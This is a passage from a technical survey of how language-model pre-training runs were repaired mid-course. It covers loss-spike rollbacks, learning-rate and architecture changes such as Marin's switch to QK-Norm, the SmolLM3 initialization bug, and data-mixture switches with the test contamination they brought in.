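Size alone does not explain how often a model was rolled back. The 7-billion-weight model had more rollbacks than any other, while those with 32 and 36 billion were fairly stable. The number of spikes did not determine the number of rollbacks either, since the 3.7-billion-weight model had more than 200 spike episodes and only one rollback.

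In K2-V2, the vast majority of spikes occurred in the first 40% of training. The comparable K2-Horizon model, with 32 billion weights, had only 52% of its spikes in that period. The K2 Team suspects the learning rate explains the difference, since it fell gradually in K2-V2 but stayed at its peak in all but the smallest K2-Horizon model. The smallest model's learning rate did fall, and 91% of its spikes came early. The largest model also became much more stable in mid-training, when its learning rate was lower for most of that stage. It needed three rollbacks during mid-training, none longer than 1,249 steps.

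Engineers had little chance of predicting the spikes. The K2 Team tested whether the overall size of the gradient predicted them in the largest run. It did so only in the last ten steps before a spike, when an increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the gradient's size nearly doubled the odds of a spike. An increase that late may already be part of the spike.

The hardest stretch came near the end of phase 1, when the loss rose twentyfold to about 18 at about step 199,555. Engineers resumed training from step 199,500. Of ten such resumes, six reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within the next few steps. Engineers then went back to step 196,000. That run passed the steps where the earlier attempts had spiked without a spike of its own, and so did four later resumes from step 199,500.

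If the replays used the same batches in the same order, as the word suggests, then only the model's state differed, which makes this close to the control experiment missing from the account of PaLM. Rounding varies slightly between executions, and over 3,500 steps those differences can grow enough to change the weights noticeably. If the earlier and later attempts had been equally likely to fail, all five spikes would have fallen among the first six of the eleven attempts only about once in 77 times. This is a rough guide because the attempts were not fully independent, but it suggests that the old checkpoint at step 199,500 was part of the problem.

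Going back far enough can therefore work without skipping data, but it may require repeating more training. The engineers discarded about 3,500 steps here, compared with about 100 at a time for PaLM. Skipping changes the data the model trains on next, whereas a replay relies on small differences that take time to grow.

After the deeper rollback, new spikes appeared near steps 199,860 and 199,900, and again near step 200,520. After more than forty resumes from step 200,500, the run progressed only after a restart from step 200,000. This resembles the delay that Chen and colleagues found in their small models.

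The deepest rollback of the run discarded

4,217 steps × 33.55 million tokens ≈ 141 billion tokens,

or about 0.9% of the 15.1 trillion tokens in both phases of pre-training. The deepest rollback for the 7-billion-weight model erased about 441 billion tokens, or 2% of its run. Since that model uses less than a third as much computing per token, the two losses were about equally expensive. These sums cover single events. The total waste also includes the other rollbacks and the many shorter returns to the latest checkpoint.

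### Runs without rollbacks

Some large runs have avoided the problem. In December 2024, DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3, a model with 671 billion weights, without any rollback or irrecoverable loss spike. That wording allows for spikes that faded by themselves. DeepSeek did not repeat this success with its next generation, V4, which suggests that one smooth run is weak evidence of how a larger model with a different design will train.

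*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from the Chinese company StepFun, reports only one isolated loss spike during pre-training. It plots the unsmoothed loss at every step after the first few, so averaging cannot have hidden other spikes. StepFun still had to deal with numerical errors in Muon, experts that stopped contributing and extreme values in a few other experts, and it credits its detailed monitoring for the run's stability.

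Smaller runs often have spikes and continue without intervention. *Manacá-1B* (2026), which describes a Portuguese-language model with about a billion weights, reports a handful of sharp jumps in the size of the gradient, from a normal value of about 0.1 to as high as 24.5. The loss spiked each time but recovered within a step or two, and the program never discarded an update. The biological models in *BioMatrix* also had several spikes and recovered without intervention. Molybog and colleagues saw most spikes fade within about a dozen steps even in a model with 546 billion weights.

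If a team reports no rollbacks, the run may have had no loss spikes, the spikes may have faded, or the team may have chosen to tolerate them. Comparing two runs requires knowing how often the loss spiked in each and each team's rule for rolling back.

### Selecting a branch by its result

Near step 199,500, the K2 Team's failed attempts and its successful one used the same configuration, the same code and, as far as one can tell, the same data. Nothing in these settings determined which attempt would become part of the model, and the team kept the successful one because it had passed. A single return to a checkpoint after an obvious failure can be described as a repair, but that description is incomplete for these repeated attempts.

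This is selection by result, because the team sets a standard, observes several continuations and keeps one that meets it. The selection is weak, since it rejects only clear failures and does not search for the best of the good branches. The monitor also tracks only the training loss, and other measures can change independently of it. In mid-training, for example, the 3.7-billion-weight K2-Horizon model lost about 28 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, without any spike in the loss. The score had recovered by the next evaluated checkpoint, but if the drop had lasted, a rule based on training loss would still have kept that branch.

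A loss curve normally shows only the accepted trajectory. *K2-V2*, for instance, states that its pre-training loss plot omits the regions that restarts erased. For phase 1 of the largest K2-Horizon run, such a curve would show only 83 of the 267 spike episodes. It would also understate how long spikes typically lasted, because rollbacks removed wide ones such as the spike near step 84,114. The K2 Team found that half of the phase's spikes lasted four steps or fewer, but measured this on the accepted trajectory.

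Leaving out erased branches also distorts comparisons between runs. On the accepted trajectory, phase 1 had about 40 spike episodes per 100,000 steps and phase 2 had about 30, so the two phases look similar. With the erased branches included, the figures are about 127 and 45. This second comparison is also biased, because the K2 Team counts a spike again each time a replay runs into it. If each of the forty or so resumes from step 200,500 ended in a spike, they account for more than a fifth of the 184 erased episodes in phase 1.

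## Changing the learning rate, the optimizer or the network during a run

Returning to an earlier checkpoint does not change the training method, so a fault in the method can cause the same problem again. Engineers then have to alter the learning rate, limit or replace the optimizer's steps, or modify the network, while keeping the weights trained so far.

### What each change does

A lower learning rate η shortens every step, so the model learns more slowly. In the analysis by Bai and colleagues, spikes begin when η/√v exceeds a limit set by the curvature of the loss. Halving η therefore means √v can fall to half its former size before the steps overshoot. The loss usually drops soon after a cut because the weights jitter less, so an early drop is weak evidence that the cut will help in the long run.

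Clipping limits single steps. If the gradient's overall size ‖g‖ exceeds a threshold c, the program rescales it:

g ← g · c / ‖g‖

Rescaling every gradient by the same constant doesn't change AdamW's updates, because m and √v scale by the same factor, so the clipping threshold matters only relative to the usual gradient size. If that size is 0.2 and the threshold is 1.0, a gradient five times the usual size isn't clipped and contributes 25 times the usual amount to v. In *GradientStabilizer*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that clipping needs a well-tuned threshold and cuts large updates indiscriminately. Their alternative keeps each gradient's direction but replaces its size.

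The same learning rate has a different effect under a different optimizer, so a good value for one can be much too high or too low for another. Plain gradient descent applies one rate to all weights, however much their gradients differ. Muon keeps a running average of the gradient for each weight matrix and reshapes it so that the update is about equally strong in every direction. It does not use v, AdamW's running average of squared gradients.

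*The Anatomy of Implicit Bias* (2026) points out that changing the learning rate, the optimizer or the network during a run usually leaves the loss function unchanged but alters the course of training over time. Two runs that end with the same settings can therefore produce different models. Changing the network has a more immediate effect because the same weights now compute something different, so the loss can jump before the next training step.

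### Why a change often needs a fresh warm-up

If a run has lost its optimizer state, a warm-up keeps AdamW's first steps small. In a linear warm-up of 1,000 steps, the learning rates of the first 20 steps add up to

(1 + 2 + … + 20) / 1,000 = 0.21

times the peak rate. Without a warm-up they add up to 20 times the peak, so a weight could move almost a hundred times as far before v had gathered its usual 20 steps of evidence.

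The averages adapt quickly. With β₂ = 0.95, gradients from before a change account for 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6% of v after 100 steps. Many warm-ups last longer because the weights also need time to adjust. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes clearing the optimizer state at the start of each of two mid-training stages, then warming the learning rate up from zero so that the new averages could adapt to the new data. The developers set the peak at 5% of the highest pre-training rate to balance learning and forgetting.

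Raising the learning rate during a run needs a warm-up even when the optimizer state is intact. At a low rate, the weights can settle in steep, narrow regions of the loss, where suddenly returning to large steps would overshoot. Raising the rate gradually lets the weights move to flatter regions first.

The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* describes how Arcee avoided a second warm-up for its largest model. Arcee's two smaller models finished pre-training with a learning rate of zero, so it had to be warmed up again, to a tenth of the peak, before they were trained on longer documents. For the largest model, Arcee stopped the decay at a tenth of the peak and continued from there. Lowering the learning rate needs no warm-up because it makes every step smaller.

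### OPT-175B: planned and actual schedules

Meta's OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, is a well-documented early example of a schedule that engineers rewrote during training. The plan that Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, describe was simple. After 2,000 steps of warm-up, the learning rate would fall in a straight line to a tenth of its peak over 300 billion tokens. Ignoring the warm-up, the planned rate after n billion tokens was

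η(n) = 0.00012 × (1 − 0.9 · n / 300)

which gives 0.000066 at the halfway point. The rate that the engineers actually used depended on when the loss diverged.

| | Plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Linear decay to 10% of the peak | Several unplanned changes, including cuts after the loss diverged |
| Clipping threshold | 1.0 | Lowered to 0.3 early in training |
| Optimizer | AdamW | Brief trial of plain gradient descent, then AdamW again |
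| Training software | Megatron | Newer version of Megatron partway through |
| Time | About 33 days without a break | About two months, with over 100 restarts for hardware faults |

The trial of plain gradient descent ended quickly because the loss stopped improving. The new software version reduced the growth of the activations (the numbers passed between layers) and made training faster.

Many of the divergences involved the number format. Meta stored the weights in FP16, a 16-bit format in which very small gradients round to zero. To prevent this, the program multiplied the loss by a scaling factor before computing the gradients, then divided the gradients by the same factor. Such programs normally lower the factor whenever a gradient becomes too large for the format, so a factor below 1 means that gradients overflow even without being enlarged.

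Zhang and colleagues noticed that divergences coincided with the factor crashing to zero and the last layer's activations suddenly growing. They therefore chose checkpoints where the factor was still at least 1 and after which the activations shrank. Simply resetting the factor rescued the run after some divergences but not others.

Lowering the learning rate and going back to such a checkpoint let training recover. Because the engineers did both together, it's unclear how much the lower rate contributed. In the largest K2-Horizon run, going back far enough sometimes worked without any change in settings.

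Teague's *Has It Trained Yet?* (2022) includes notes on a talk by Susan Zhang, who helped lead the project. Five engineers had about 1,000 GPUs for three months. They spent the first month on about ten false starts, changing settings such as weight decay and clipping and often reversing the changes. The eleventh run was meant to be the full one, but it also ran into trouble, and instabilities returned in the twelfth. The team had no formal process for experiments and settled most questions by debate. Teague also records that not using bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a much wider range than float16, was an oversight. If so, a choice the team didn't examine before launch probably caused some of the later improvised changes.

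Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) announced the release of the project's notes, including a full logbook of day-to-day training. According to Teague, this was apparently the first time a large language model's developers had published such a log. Readers can use it to compare the planned schedule with the decisions that replaced it.

*Reactive Optimizers* (2026) cites OPT as a case of people writing the schedule during the run, and uses AI agents for the same task. The agents read measurements from the run and edit its optimizer code, with a separate schedule for each group of weights. Their schedules differ from run to run, and several raise a learning rate partway through, which people now rarely do. A developer who uses such a system can plan how the learning rate will be chosen without knowing what it will be.

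### K2-V2: a floor under the learning rate

*K2-V2* reports three small experiments with the learning rate, on a model with 257 million weights. The loss on held-out text was 2.815 when the rate followed a cosine curve to zero, 2.817 when it fell in a straight line to zero, and 2.845 when it followed a cosine curve that stopped at 10% of the peak. The K2 Team chose the cosine curve to zero for K2-V2.

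During the main run, the training loss and the overall size of the weights stopped changing much once the learning rate had fallen below 1% of its peak. The team then held the rate at that level, 0.0000015, for the rest of pre-training.

The size of the change follows from the shape of the curve. If x is the fraction of the schedule completed, the rate reaches 1% of its peak when

(1 + cos πx) / 2 = 0.01

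which gives x ≈ 0.936. The floor therefore affected about the last 6% of the run, some 80,000 steps and 780 billion tokens. Over that stretch the original curve would have averaged about a third of the floor, so the new schedule roughly tripled the distance the weights could travel.

The K2 Team says that the floor prevented stagnation and made the move into mid-training simpler. It also warns that very small learning rates can interact badly with limited numerical precision. However, the loss is expected to flatten as the steps shrink towards zero, and a model can still benefit from those small steps. The team does not report a second run that followed the original curve to its end. The pilot experiments also did not test a 1% floor, which is much closer to zero than to the 10% floor that did worse. The change was a reasonable response to something the team had not foreseen, but its effect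 on the finished model is unknown.

### Marin 32B before step 80,000

Marin, an open laboratory that began at Stanford University, expects to change its models during training. In what it calls the "Tootsie Roll" process, it starts early, measures a great deal and makes changes as evidence comes in. According to *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025), one researcher kept the 32-billion-weight model's run going through the summer of 2025, mostly while working on other projects.

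Marin's retrospective on the run describes a 64-layer network in the style of Meta's Llama models, trained with AdamW at a peak learning rate of 0.0007. Each batch held 33.6 million tokens. At step 18,500, spare hardware became scarce and Marin moved from four groups of Google's TPU processors to three. The batch of 8,192 sequences did not divide evenly by three, so Marin used 7,680 sequences until another move at step 21,010.

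The loss spiked much more often than it had for Marin's 8-billion-parameter model, but it recovered quickly each time. Some outsiders who followed the public run said the model was doomed, while others thought the spikes looked acceptable. Marin kept training but added three safeguards.

Marin's loss spikes usually followed unusually large gradients. Gradient size was normally about 0.2, far below the gradient-clipping threshold of 1.0. So Marin lowered the threshold to 0.2 at about step 56,400, but the spikes continued.

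**A filter on updates.** Marin had noticed that the optimizer's updates always grew before the gradients did. Wortsman, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) had linked such a pattern in models of images and text to the lag in v. Clipping the gradient cannot prevent the resulting large steps, because it happens before AdamW divides by √v. From step 72,233, Marin therefore shrank any finished update whose size was more than two standard deviations above the average of the previous 128 steps. If the sizes were normally distributed, this would affect about one healthy step in 44. The filter may have made the spikes milder but did not stop them.

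**Skipping updates.** On the advice of Luca Soldaini, Marin also copied a rule from the OLMo models that discards an oversized update altogether.

Marin then switched the update filter off by mistake from about step 74,000 to step 80,000. Near the end of that period, the loss jumped in what Marin called a "Bad Spike" in its notes at the time. The spike was small, but the loss did not return to its earlier level. The missing filter may have contributed, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the run had been unstable before and became unstable again after Marin restored the filter.

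Marin first tried skipping the step that had caused the trouble. It then rebuilt the optimizer state, a procedure it called "necromancy". The filter needs a history of recent updates as a baseline, so Marin copied that history from the last good checkpoint into the saved state. Training was stable for a few thousand steps before the spikes returned.

In the next attempt, Marin kept the existing weights but replaced AdamW with Muon, at a learning rate of 0.002. The loss looked better at first, but Marin notes that this was partly because Muon's settings were still warming up. Later the loss climbed steadily, and Marin gave up the attempt. This is weak evidence about Muon, because Marin had kept a schedule designed for AdamW and had not tuned the new optimizer.

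Marin concluded that the network's attention layers caused the problem, rather than the optimizer state. The failed repairs make this plausible but don't prove it. Neither of Marin's accounts mentions trying a lower learning rate, which had helped Meta with OPT-175B. Marin also acknowledges that better settings might have made its original network stable.

### QK-Norm

Attention layers let each token draw on information from earlier ones. For the current token, the network computes a list of numbers called a query (q), and for each earlier token a key (k). Their match is scored as

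s = q · k / √d

where d is the length of the lists, 128 in Marin's network. A function called softmax then converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%.

The scores depend on the size of q and k as well as their direction, and nothing in the standard design prevents that size from growing. If two earlier tokens have scores of 2 and 1, softmax gives them 73% and 27% of the attention. If q and both keys double in size, the scores quadruple to 8 and 4, and the shares become 98% and 2%. If they double again, practically all the attention goes to one token. Small changes in q and k then have almost no effect, but a slightly larger change can suddenly switch the attention to another token.

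QK-Norm rescales every query and key before the network computes the scores:

q̂ = γ · q / √(mean of qᵢ²)

and likewise for k. Here γ stands for a set of adjustable factors, one for each number in the list. If all of them are 1, both lists have a length of √d, so no score can exceed √d, about 11.3 in Marin's case. The model can learn larger factors, but the scores can no longer grow just because the weights that produce q and k have grown.

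Many recent models use this method from the start. The online guide *QK-Norm* lists OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Google's Gemma 3 among them. Arcee adopted it for its 400-billion-weight model partly because other developers had found that attention scores grow more easily with the Muon optimizer. Arcee's final run had no loss spikes, although it used several other stabilising methods.

Marin knew about QK-Norm before launch but thought its model didn't need it. Its 8-billion-weight model had been stable, as had trial runs with 22 and 70 billion weights. The 70-billion trial was larger than the model that later failed, so Marin wasn't just extrapolating from smaller models. But a problem that takes tens of thousands of steps to develop may not appear in a short trial.

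### The change at step 80,000

Marin added QK-Norm by switching to the network design of Qwen3, a Chinese model family. Every large matrix kept its shape, so the trained weights still fitted. With one factor for each of the 128 numbers in a query and a key, the change adds only

2 × 128 × 64 layers = 16,384

weights to a model with 32 billion. The loss still jumped, because QK-Norm removed information that the attention layers had stored in the size of q and k. The rest of the network kept what it had learned.

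Marin loaded the weights from step 80,000, kept the optimizer state and warmed up the learning rate over 1,000 steps. The gradient averages saved in the optimizer state came from the old network, which is one reason to use a warm-up even when that state is complete.

The loss recovered after about 10 billion tokens according to the retrospective, or about 6.5 billion according to Marin's earlier notes. At 33.6 million tokens per step, that is about 300 or 190 steps. Both points fall well within the warm-up, when the learning rate was less than a third of its peak if it rose evenly from zero. Part of the quick recovery was therefore due to the low rate, as Marin's notes confirm. The loss briefly fell lower than it could stay, then rose and settled slightly below its previous level.

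The later steps are stronger evidence, because the spikes disappeared and did not return through step 160,000. The attempt with the rebuilt optimizer state had also started from step 80,000, but it failed within a few thousand steps. The comparison is imperfect, since the two attempts differed in more than QK-Norm, but a 1,000-step warm-up can hardly explain 80,000 stable steps.

Marin trained on 2.679 trillion tokens before the change, 2.684 trillion after it and 1.074 trillion in a final stage with different data. The share that came before the change of architecture is

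2.679 / 6.437 ≈ 42%.

Marin's model card describes the finished model's architecture as "Qwen3-style 32B with QK-Norm attention". That is correct for the released weights, but someone who read only that line would assume the network had this design from the beginning. The card also lists the phases of training, including the abandoned ones.

### SmolLM3 and a fault in the initial weights

When Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, the loss fell smoothly for the first two days, but the model's test results at about one trillion tokens were disappointing. SmolLM3 had three billion weights, compared with 1.7 billion for the older SmolLM2, and a better data mixture, yet it scored lower than SmolLM2 had at the same stage. Hugging Face could see this only because it had kept SmolLM2's intermediate checkpoints.

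The engineers had tested nearly every difference between SmolLM2 and SmolLM3 before launch. The main exception was tensor parallelism, which splits each weight matrix between GPUs. SmolLM3 needed two GPUs, whereas SmolLM2 had fitted on one. All the relevant small experiments had used the same split, so a fault in it would have affected every version the engineers compared.

To test this suspicion, they trained a 1.7-billion-weight model with SmolLM3's settings, once with the split and once without. The split version had a higher loss throughout and did worse on other tests. The cause was a single line of code that gave both GPUs the same random seed, so the two parts of a split matrix started with matching numbers instead of independent ones.

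Training does not easily remove such a fault, because two units in a layer with identical incoming and outgoing weights also receive identical gradients. They stay identical and act as a single unit, which may be why SmolLM3 performed like a much smaller model.

The engineers found and fixed the bug within a day of noticing the poor results. They repeated the comparison, which now showed no difference, ran further checks at three billion weights, and then restarted training from step one. At the expected speed of about 14,000 tokens per second per GPU, the discarded trillion tokens had taken about 20,000 GPU-hours, or a little over two days on 384 GPUs.

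Correcting the seed in the existing run would not have changed the initial weights, which had already been set. Engineers could have added noise to one half of each matrix to make the halves differ, but they would have been testing an unfamiliar repair on their main model to save two days.

### Repairing in place or starting again

Hugging Face's guide says this choice depends on how severe the problem is and what caused it. It recommends correcting many faults, including most loss spikes, during the run. SmolLM3 was an exception because the team expected to end up with a model no better than SmolLM2 at almost twice the cost.

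A rough calculation makes the trade-off clearer. Let T be the cost of repeating the training done so far, r the cost of trying a repair and p the chance that it works. A successful repair may still leave the model worse than a fresh one, so let q be the cost of the extra training that would make up the difference. If the repair fails, the team has to start again anyway. The expected cost of trying the repair first is

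r + p·q + (1 − p)·T

and the cost of starting again immediately is T. Trying the repair is cheaper if

r < p · (T − q).

For Marin, T was 80,000 steps. A 2,000-step trial of QK-Norm that left no lasting damage would have been worth running if its chance of success was above 2.5%. The Marin team reasoned in much the same way in its notes, where the worst case was that the repaired run would diverge and the team would discard it.

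For SmolLM3, T was one trillion tokens. If the fault wasted almost half of an 11-trillion-token run, q was about five trillion and T − q was negative, so starting again was the better choice even if the existing run was certain to finish. If the team had discovered the same fault after nine trillion tokens, then by the same calculation, finishing the flawed model would have been better.

**Sunk cost.** The formula leaves out money already spent. T is the future cost of getting back to the same point, and it matters only if the existing weights are still useful. Marin's decision to attempt the repair was sound because most of the network was still good and the attempt was cheap, although its motto for the repair, "No flop left behind" (a flop is one arithmetic operation), sounds like a refusal to accept losses.

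Restarting a run may look cheaper than repairing it but be impossible in the time left. Meta had its GPUs for three months and needed about 33 days of uninterrupted training for OPT-175B. In the first month, it had time for ten false starts. By the last month, a new run could not have finished in time, so Meta could get a finished model only by repairing the existing run.

**Confidence in the diagnosis.** The formula assumes that a fresh start will succeed, which is doubtful if nobody knows what went wrong. Before starting a new run, Hugging Face reproduced its fault in a smaller model and showed that the correction removed it. Marin had no such test. If it had started again with only its earlier safeguards, the run might have failed the same way after another 80,000 steps. Marin instead tried QK-Norm on the existing weights, which tested the diagnosis and, when it worked, allowed the run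 to continue.

The repair's lasting effect, q, is the hardest quantity to estimate, because measuring it requires the fresh run that the repair was meant to avoid. The Google Open Source Blog reports that the finished Marin model beat OLMo 2 32B, the previous best fully open model of its size, on 32 of 42 tests. A repaired run can produce a strong model, but a Marin 32B with QK-Norm from the first step might have been better.

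Quick fixes also accumulate in the training software. Before the final start of SmolLM3's training, Hugging Face replaced a faulty data-loading program with an older one and shuffled the text in advance instead of changing how the program read it. Both fixes worked, but Hugging Face warns in its guide that too many such shortcuts make a system hard to maintain or improve.

Marin regrets not testing QK-Norm earlier and would prefer a run without changes, but it expects that its first model at each new size will often need mid-run changes.

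## Switching the data mixture partway through

Engineers can also change the data mixture, which is the proportion of training text drawn from each source, while leaving the learning rate, the optimizer and the network as they are. This does not require editing the weights directly, because the network can process any text that its tokenizer can encode.

A team may change the data mixture during a run because it scheduled the change before launch, because it decided on the change after the run began, or because someone found an error in the data. The first is routine operation, and the other two are interventions. All three can look the same on a plot of the training loss.

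### What the loss curve shows

The training loss is an average over the text in the batch. If source i makes up a share wᵢ of that text and the model's loss on it is Lᵢ, the training loss is

L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + …

Changing the data mixture changes the training loss at once, even if the weights stay the same. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.4 on web text and 1.0 on code. With 90% web text and 10% code, its training loss is 2.26. If the mixture changes to 70% web text and 30% code, the loss becomes 1.98. The loss curve drops by 0.28 and stays lower, although the model predicts each kind of text exactly as well as before.

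The largest K2-Horizon model's loss rose from 0.88 at the end of phase 1 to 0.98 at the end of phase 2. The K2 Team cautions in *K2-Horizon* that the two levels are not directly comparable because the phases used different text, so the rise does not by itself show that the model got worse.

Teams therefore also measure the loss on fixed texts held back from training. This is better evidence, but the choice of training text can distort it too. Marin twice switched its 8-billion-parameter model to more selected text while lowering the learning rate. The loss on one held-out set of web pages rose the first time and fell the second, and Marin suspects that differences in the sources' formatting were the cause. On some other held-out texts, lowering the learning rate for longer raised the loss because those texts ended in a space and Marin's training text did not. As the model learned its training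 text better, that final space added more to the loss.

Held-out loss can help show whether the text or the model has changed. No curve shows whether the team had scheduled the change, because that depends on what the team decided and when.

### A scheduled switch with an unscheduled addition

Arcee trained Trinity Large, its model with 400 billion weights, on data divided into three phases. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, the data company DatologyAI prepared 20 trillion tokens, split 13:4:3 across the phases, and Arcee trained on 17 trillion in the same ratio, or about 11, 3.4 and 2.6 trillion per phase. Later phases contained more code, mathematics and science, and better text of each kind. Arcee divided the data for its two smaller models similarly, so it had probably settled the outline before the large run began.

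The run had no loss spikes, so nothing forced Arcee to intervene. But its engineers worried about long documents. Their program filled each training sequence from a stream of documents, and a document longer than one sequence simply continued in the next. A single long document could therefore take up several neighbouring places and tilt a whole batch towards its subject. Just before phase 3, they added a buffer that works as follows:

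1. The program keeps thousands of documents in memory, up to 8,192 per GPU, and notes how far it has read in each.
2. To fill a training sequence, it picks a document at random and reads on from where it last stopped.
3. If the document ends before the sequence is full, it picks another.
4. When half the documents are used up, it loads new ones.

The pieces of a long document now go into many batches. This changes the order and grouping of the text but not the mixture.

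Arcee measured the buffer's effect by the gap between the highest loss in any part of a batch and the batch's average loss. In a small experiment, the buffer reduced this gap by 46%, and the old program needed batches seven times as large to match it. In the main run, the gap shrank by a factor of 4.2 and the variation in loss from step to step by a factor of 2.4. The improvised switch to the buffer coincided with a scheduled change of data, so the loss curve shows their combined effect, and Arcee notes that this makes a direct comparison difficult. The small experiment supports the claim that the buffer helped, but it doesn't show that the buffer caused the whole improvement in the main run.

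### Switching when text, machines or time run out

Marin's 8-billion-parameter model is the clearest published case of developers choosing the data mixture during training. They trained it on about 12.75 trillion tokens in five phases, none of which they planned in advance.

| Phase | Trillions of tokens | Main text | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kestrel | 0–2.7 | 92.6% DCLM (filtered web text), 6.1% code, 1.3% mathematics and science | Launch with the best public dataset of the time |
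| Ocelot | 2.7–3.78 | The same | Access to different processors |
| Jellyfish | 3.78–4.78 | About 70% selected web text and code, 30% papers, mathematics and reference works | DCLM was running low |
| Phoenix | 4.78–11.1 | Nemotron-CC (Nvidia's web collection) and code | More time for training |
| Starling | 11.1–12.75 | 70% Nemotron-CC, 30% selected sources | Time was running low |

The five phases involve only three changes of mixture, because Ocelot changed the batch size and learning rate but kept the data. Marin switched mixtures because of the supply of text, the machines and the schedule, never because the model was learning badly. It had intended from the start to add new datasets as they appeared, so it expected the mixture to change but didn't know when or to what.

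Marin chose the new text partly on the basis of short trials it ran before Jellyfish. In these trials, it continued training a partly trained model on 70% ordinary training text and 30% text from a candidate source. Supposedly high-quality sources, such as scientific papers and Wikipedia, lowered the loss on similar held-out text but did not raise test scores. Marin attributes this to the ordinary web containing more quiz-like questions and answers. Scores improved when half of the added text came from FLAN, a Google collection of instructions with answers.

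Marin nevertheless left FLAN out of Jellyfish because its repetitive templates looked suspicious. It also left out several synthetic mathematics datasets, which it later called a mistake. A short side run from the end of Jellyfish added both, and the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose from 50.9% to 61.1%. The finished model, trained on eight trillion more tokens, scored 61.3%. Much of its gain could therefore have come from a small amount of suitable text rather than from the length of the run. These scores should be treated with caution, because Marin warns that its sources contain many questions from common tests.

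The switches went smoothly. For Phoenix, Marin blended old and new sources for 2,000 steps, or about 25 billion tokens, while raising the learning rate tenfold. Marin expected a large loss spike, but the jump was smaller, and the loss then settled slightly below its level before Jellyfish. Because the text had changed, the lower loss is weak evidence that the model improved.

The K2 Team changed the mixture of its largest model after 7.05 trillion tokens for a related reason. The run had started before all the data pipelines were final, according to a footnote in *K2-Horizon*. These pipelines produced roughly ten trillion tokens of synthetic text for the K2-Horizon models, and waiting for them would have delayed the run. The new mixture contained more web text and moved weight from source code to text containing reasoning about code.

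The team chose the second mixture so that the average over both phases would match the final mixture of its other models. Let f be the target share of some kind of text and p₁ its share in the first phase. With 7.05 trillion tokens in the first phase and 8.05 trillion in the second, the share in the second has to be

p₂ = f + (7.05 / 8.05) · (f − p₁)

If, for example, the target for web text was 33% and the first phase had only 25%, the second phase needed 40% to make up the shortfall. The overall share then matches the target, although the model trains on the text in a different order.

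The team probably expected to change the mixture at some point, since it started training with unfinished data, and worked out the details during the run. It could hardly have fixed the new proportions at launch, because they depended on a final mixture that had probably not been settled yet. It is unclear from the footnote whether the team had already chosen a date for the switch.

Unfinished data can have effects that a later switch in the mixture can't remove. Arcee trained Trinity Large's tokenizer before the model's multilingual text was final, so the tokenizer underrepresents non-English languages. Chinese text takes about 12% more tokens than with DeepSeek's tokenizer. The K2 Team could compensate for its early mixture, but Arcee had to keep its tokenizer once training had begun.

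### Switching when test scores stall

*GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes a different trigger. A group at the French research institute Inria trained three French–English models, with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion weights, and changed the learning rate or the mixture when a model's average score on a set of tests stopped rising. The group had no computing time to restart a failed run and could use one of its two clusters for only three months.

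The 8-billion-weight model went through six changes in four trillion tokens:

| Trillions of tokens | Change |
|---|---|
| 1.8 | Under 2% instruction-like text added, after a plateau |
| 2.5 | Learning rate lowered to 0.00009, after a plateau |
| 3.0 | Less web text, more selected and synthetic text |
| 3.2 | Learning rate lowered to 0.00003, after a plateau |
| 3.5 | Training questions from popular tests added, about 0.7% of the mixture |
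| 3.9 | Instruction-like text raised to about 20% |

Some switches were not responses to stalled progress. The group changed the largest model's data mixture three times, even though the model's average score rose throughout its two trillion tokens of training.

A test used to decide when to change training is no longer an independent measure of the result, and here almost all the tests serve both purposes. For the smallest and largest models, the average used to track the run consists of exactly the tests in the main results table. For the 8-billion-weight model, eight of the ten tests are the same.

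How much this inflates the scores depends on how the tests influenced the model. If a team trains many branches and keeps the one with the best score, it partly selects for luck. Godey and colleagues mostly used the scores to decide when to act, and only a few times per model, so luck can't have raised the scores much. The greater risk is that each change moves the training text closer to the style of the tests. From 3.5 trillion tokens onwards, the 8-billion-weight model's training data included the tests' own training questions.

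Yet its average rose only from 66.9% at 3.5 trillion tokens to 67.1% at 4 trillion. It also stayed below OLMo 2 with seven billion weights (68.9%) and EuroLLM with nine billion (73.1%). The group then trained a separate version that deliberately included the test questions and answers, but its average reached only 70.1%. The steering therefore compromised the tests as independent evidence, even though it didn't produce high scores. The scores also need to be treated with care because the group had decided not to remove leaked test questions from its training data, partly because competitors might not remove them either.

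Godey and colleagues also gave several models the openings of texts, such as abstracts of scientific papers that appeared after the models' training data ended, and asked a larger language model to judge the continuations. On the abstracts, their 8-billion-weight model did better than OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1, although it scored lower on science tests. This comparison is cleaner evidence in one respect, because the team did not use it to steer the training, but it depends on the judgments of a single model.

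It is harder to tell whether the switches helped. No second run continued with the old mixture for comparison, and test averages fluctuate, so a team that acts only after a disappointing stretch will often see an improvement whatever it does. Some changes also coincided with a low learning rate, which improves results by itself. The 1.5-billion-weight model improved abruptly when its mixture first changed, at 1.5 trillion tokens, but the next 1.5 trillion tokens brought little further improvement. Godey and colleagues could not test the effect of frequent switching, but they suspect that introducing instruction-like text so early may have made the scores stall.

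### Correcting the data of Marin 32B

Marin's 32-billion-weight model went through a third kind of switch in its final stage. After the new attention layers ended its loss spikes, the model trained until step 160,000, by which point it had trained on all of Nemotron-CC once. Marin then repeated the Starling recipe in a stage it called Bison, training for 32,000 steps on 70% Nemotron-CC and 30% selected sources with a falling learning rate.

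Bison did well on most tests, but its GSM8K score of 54.7% was almost 22 points below OLMo 2 32B's. Marin found that the training data contained GSM8K's test questions, which came from a file in Dolmino, a collection made for OLMo 2. Marin had already changed its software to drop the file, but the cluster still held an older copy of the prepared data.

Leaked questions normally raise a score, but here they seem to have lowered it because the leaked copy used a different format. The standard version of GSM8K marks each calculation in its worked solutions with special tags, which the leaked copy left out. According to Marin, the model had learned the solutions without tags and assigned the tagged versions such low probability that it did much worse on them. With a prompt in the leaked format, its score looked far more reasonable. The leak may not be the whole explanation, since Bison also did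 poorly on MATH, a harder mathematics test which Marin has no reason to think leaked.

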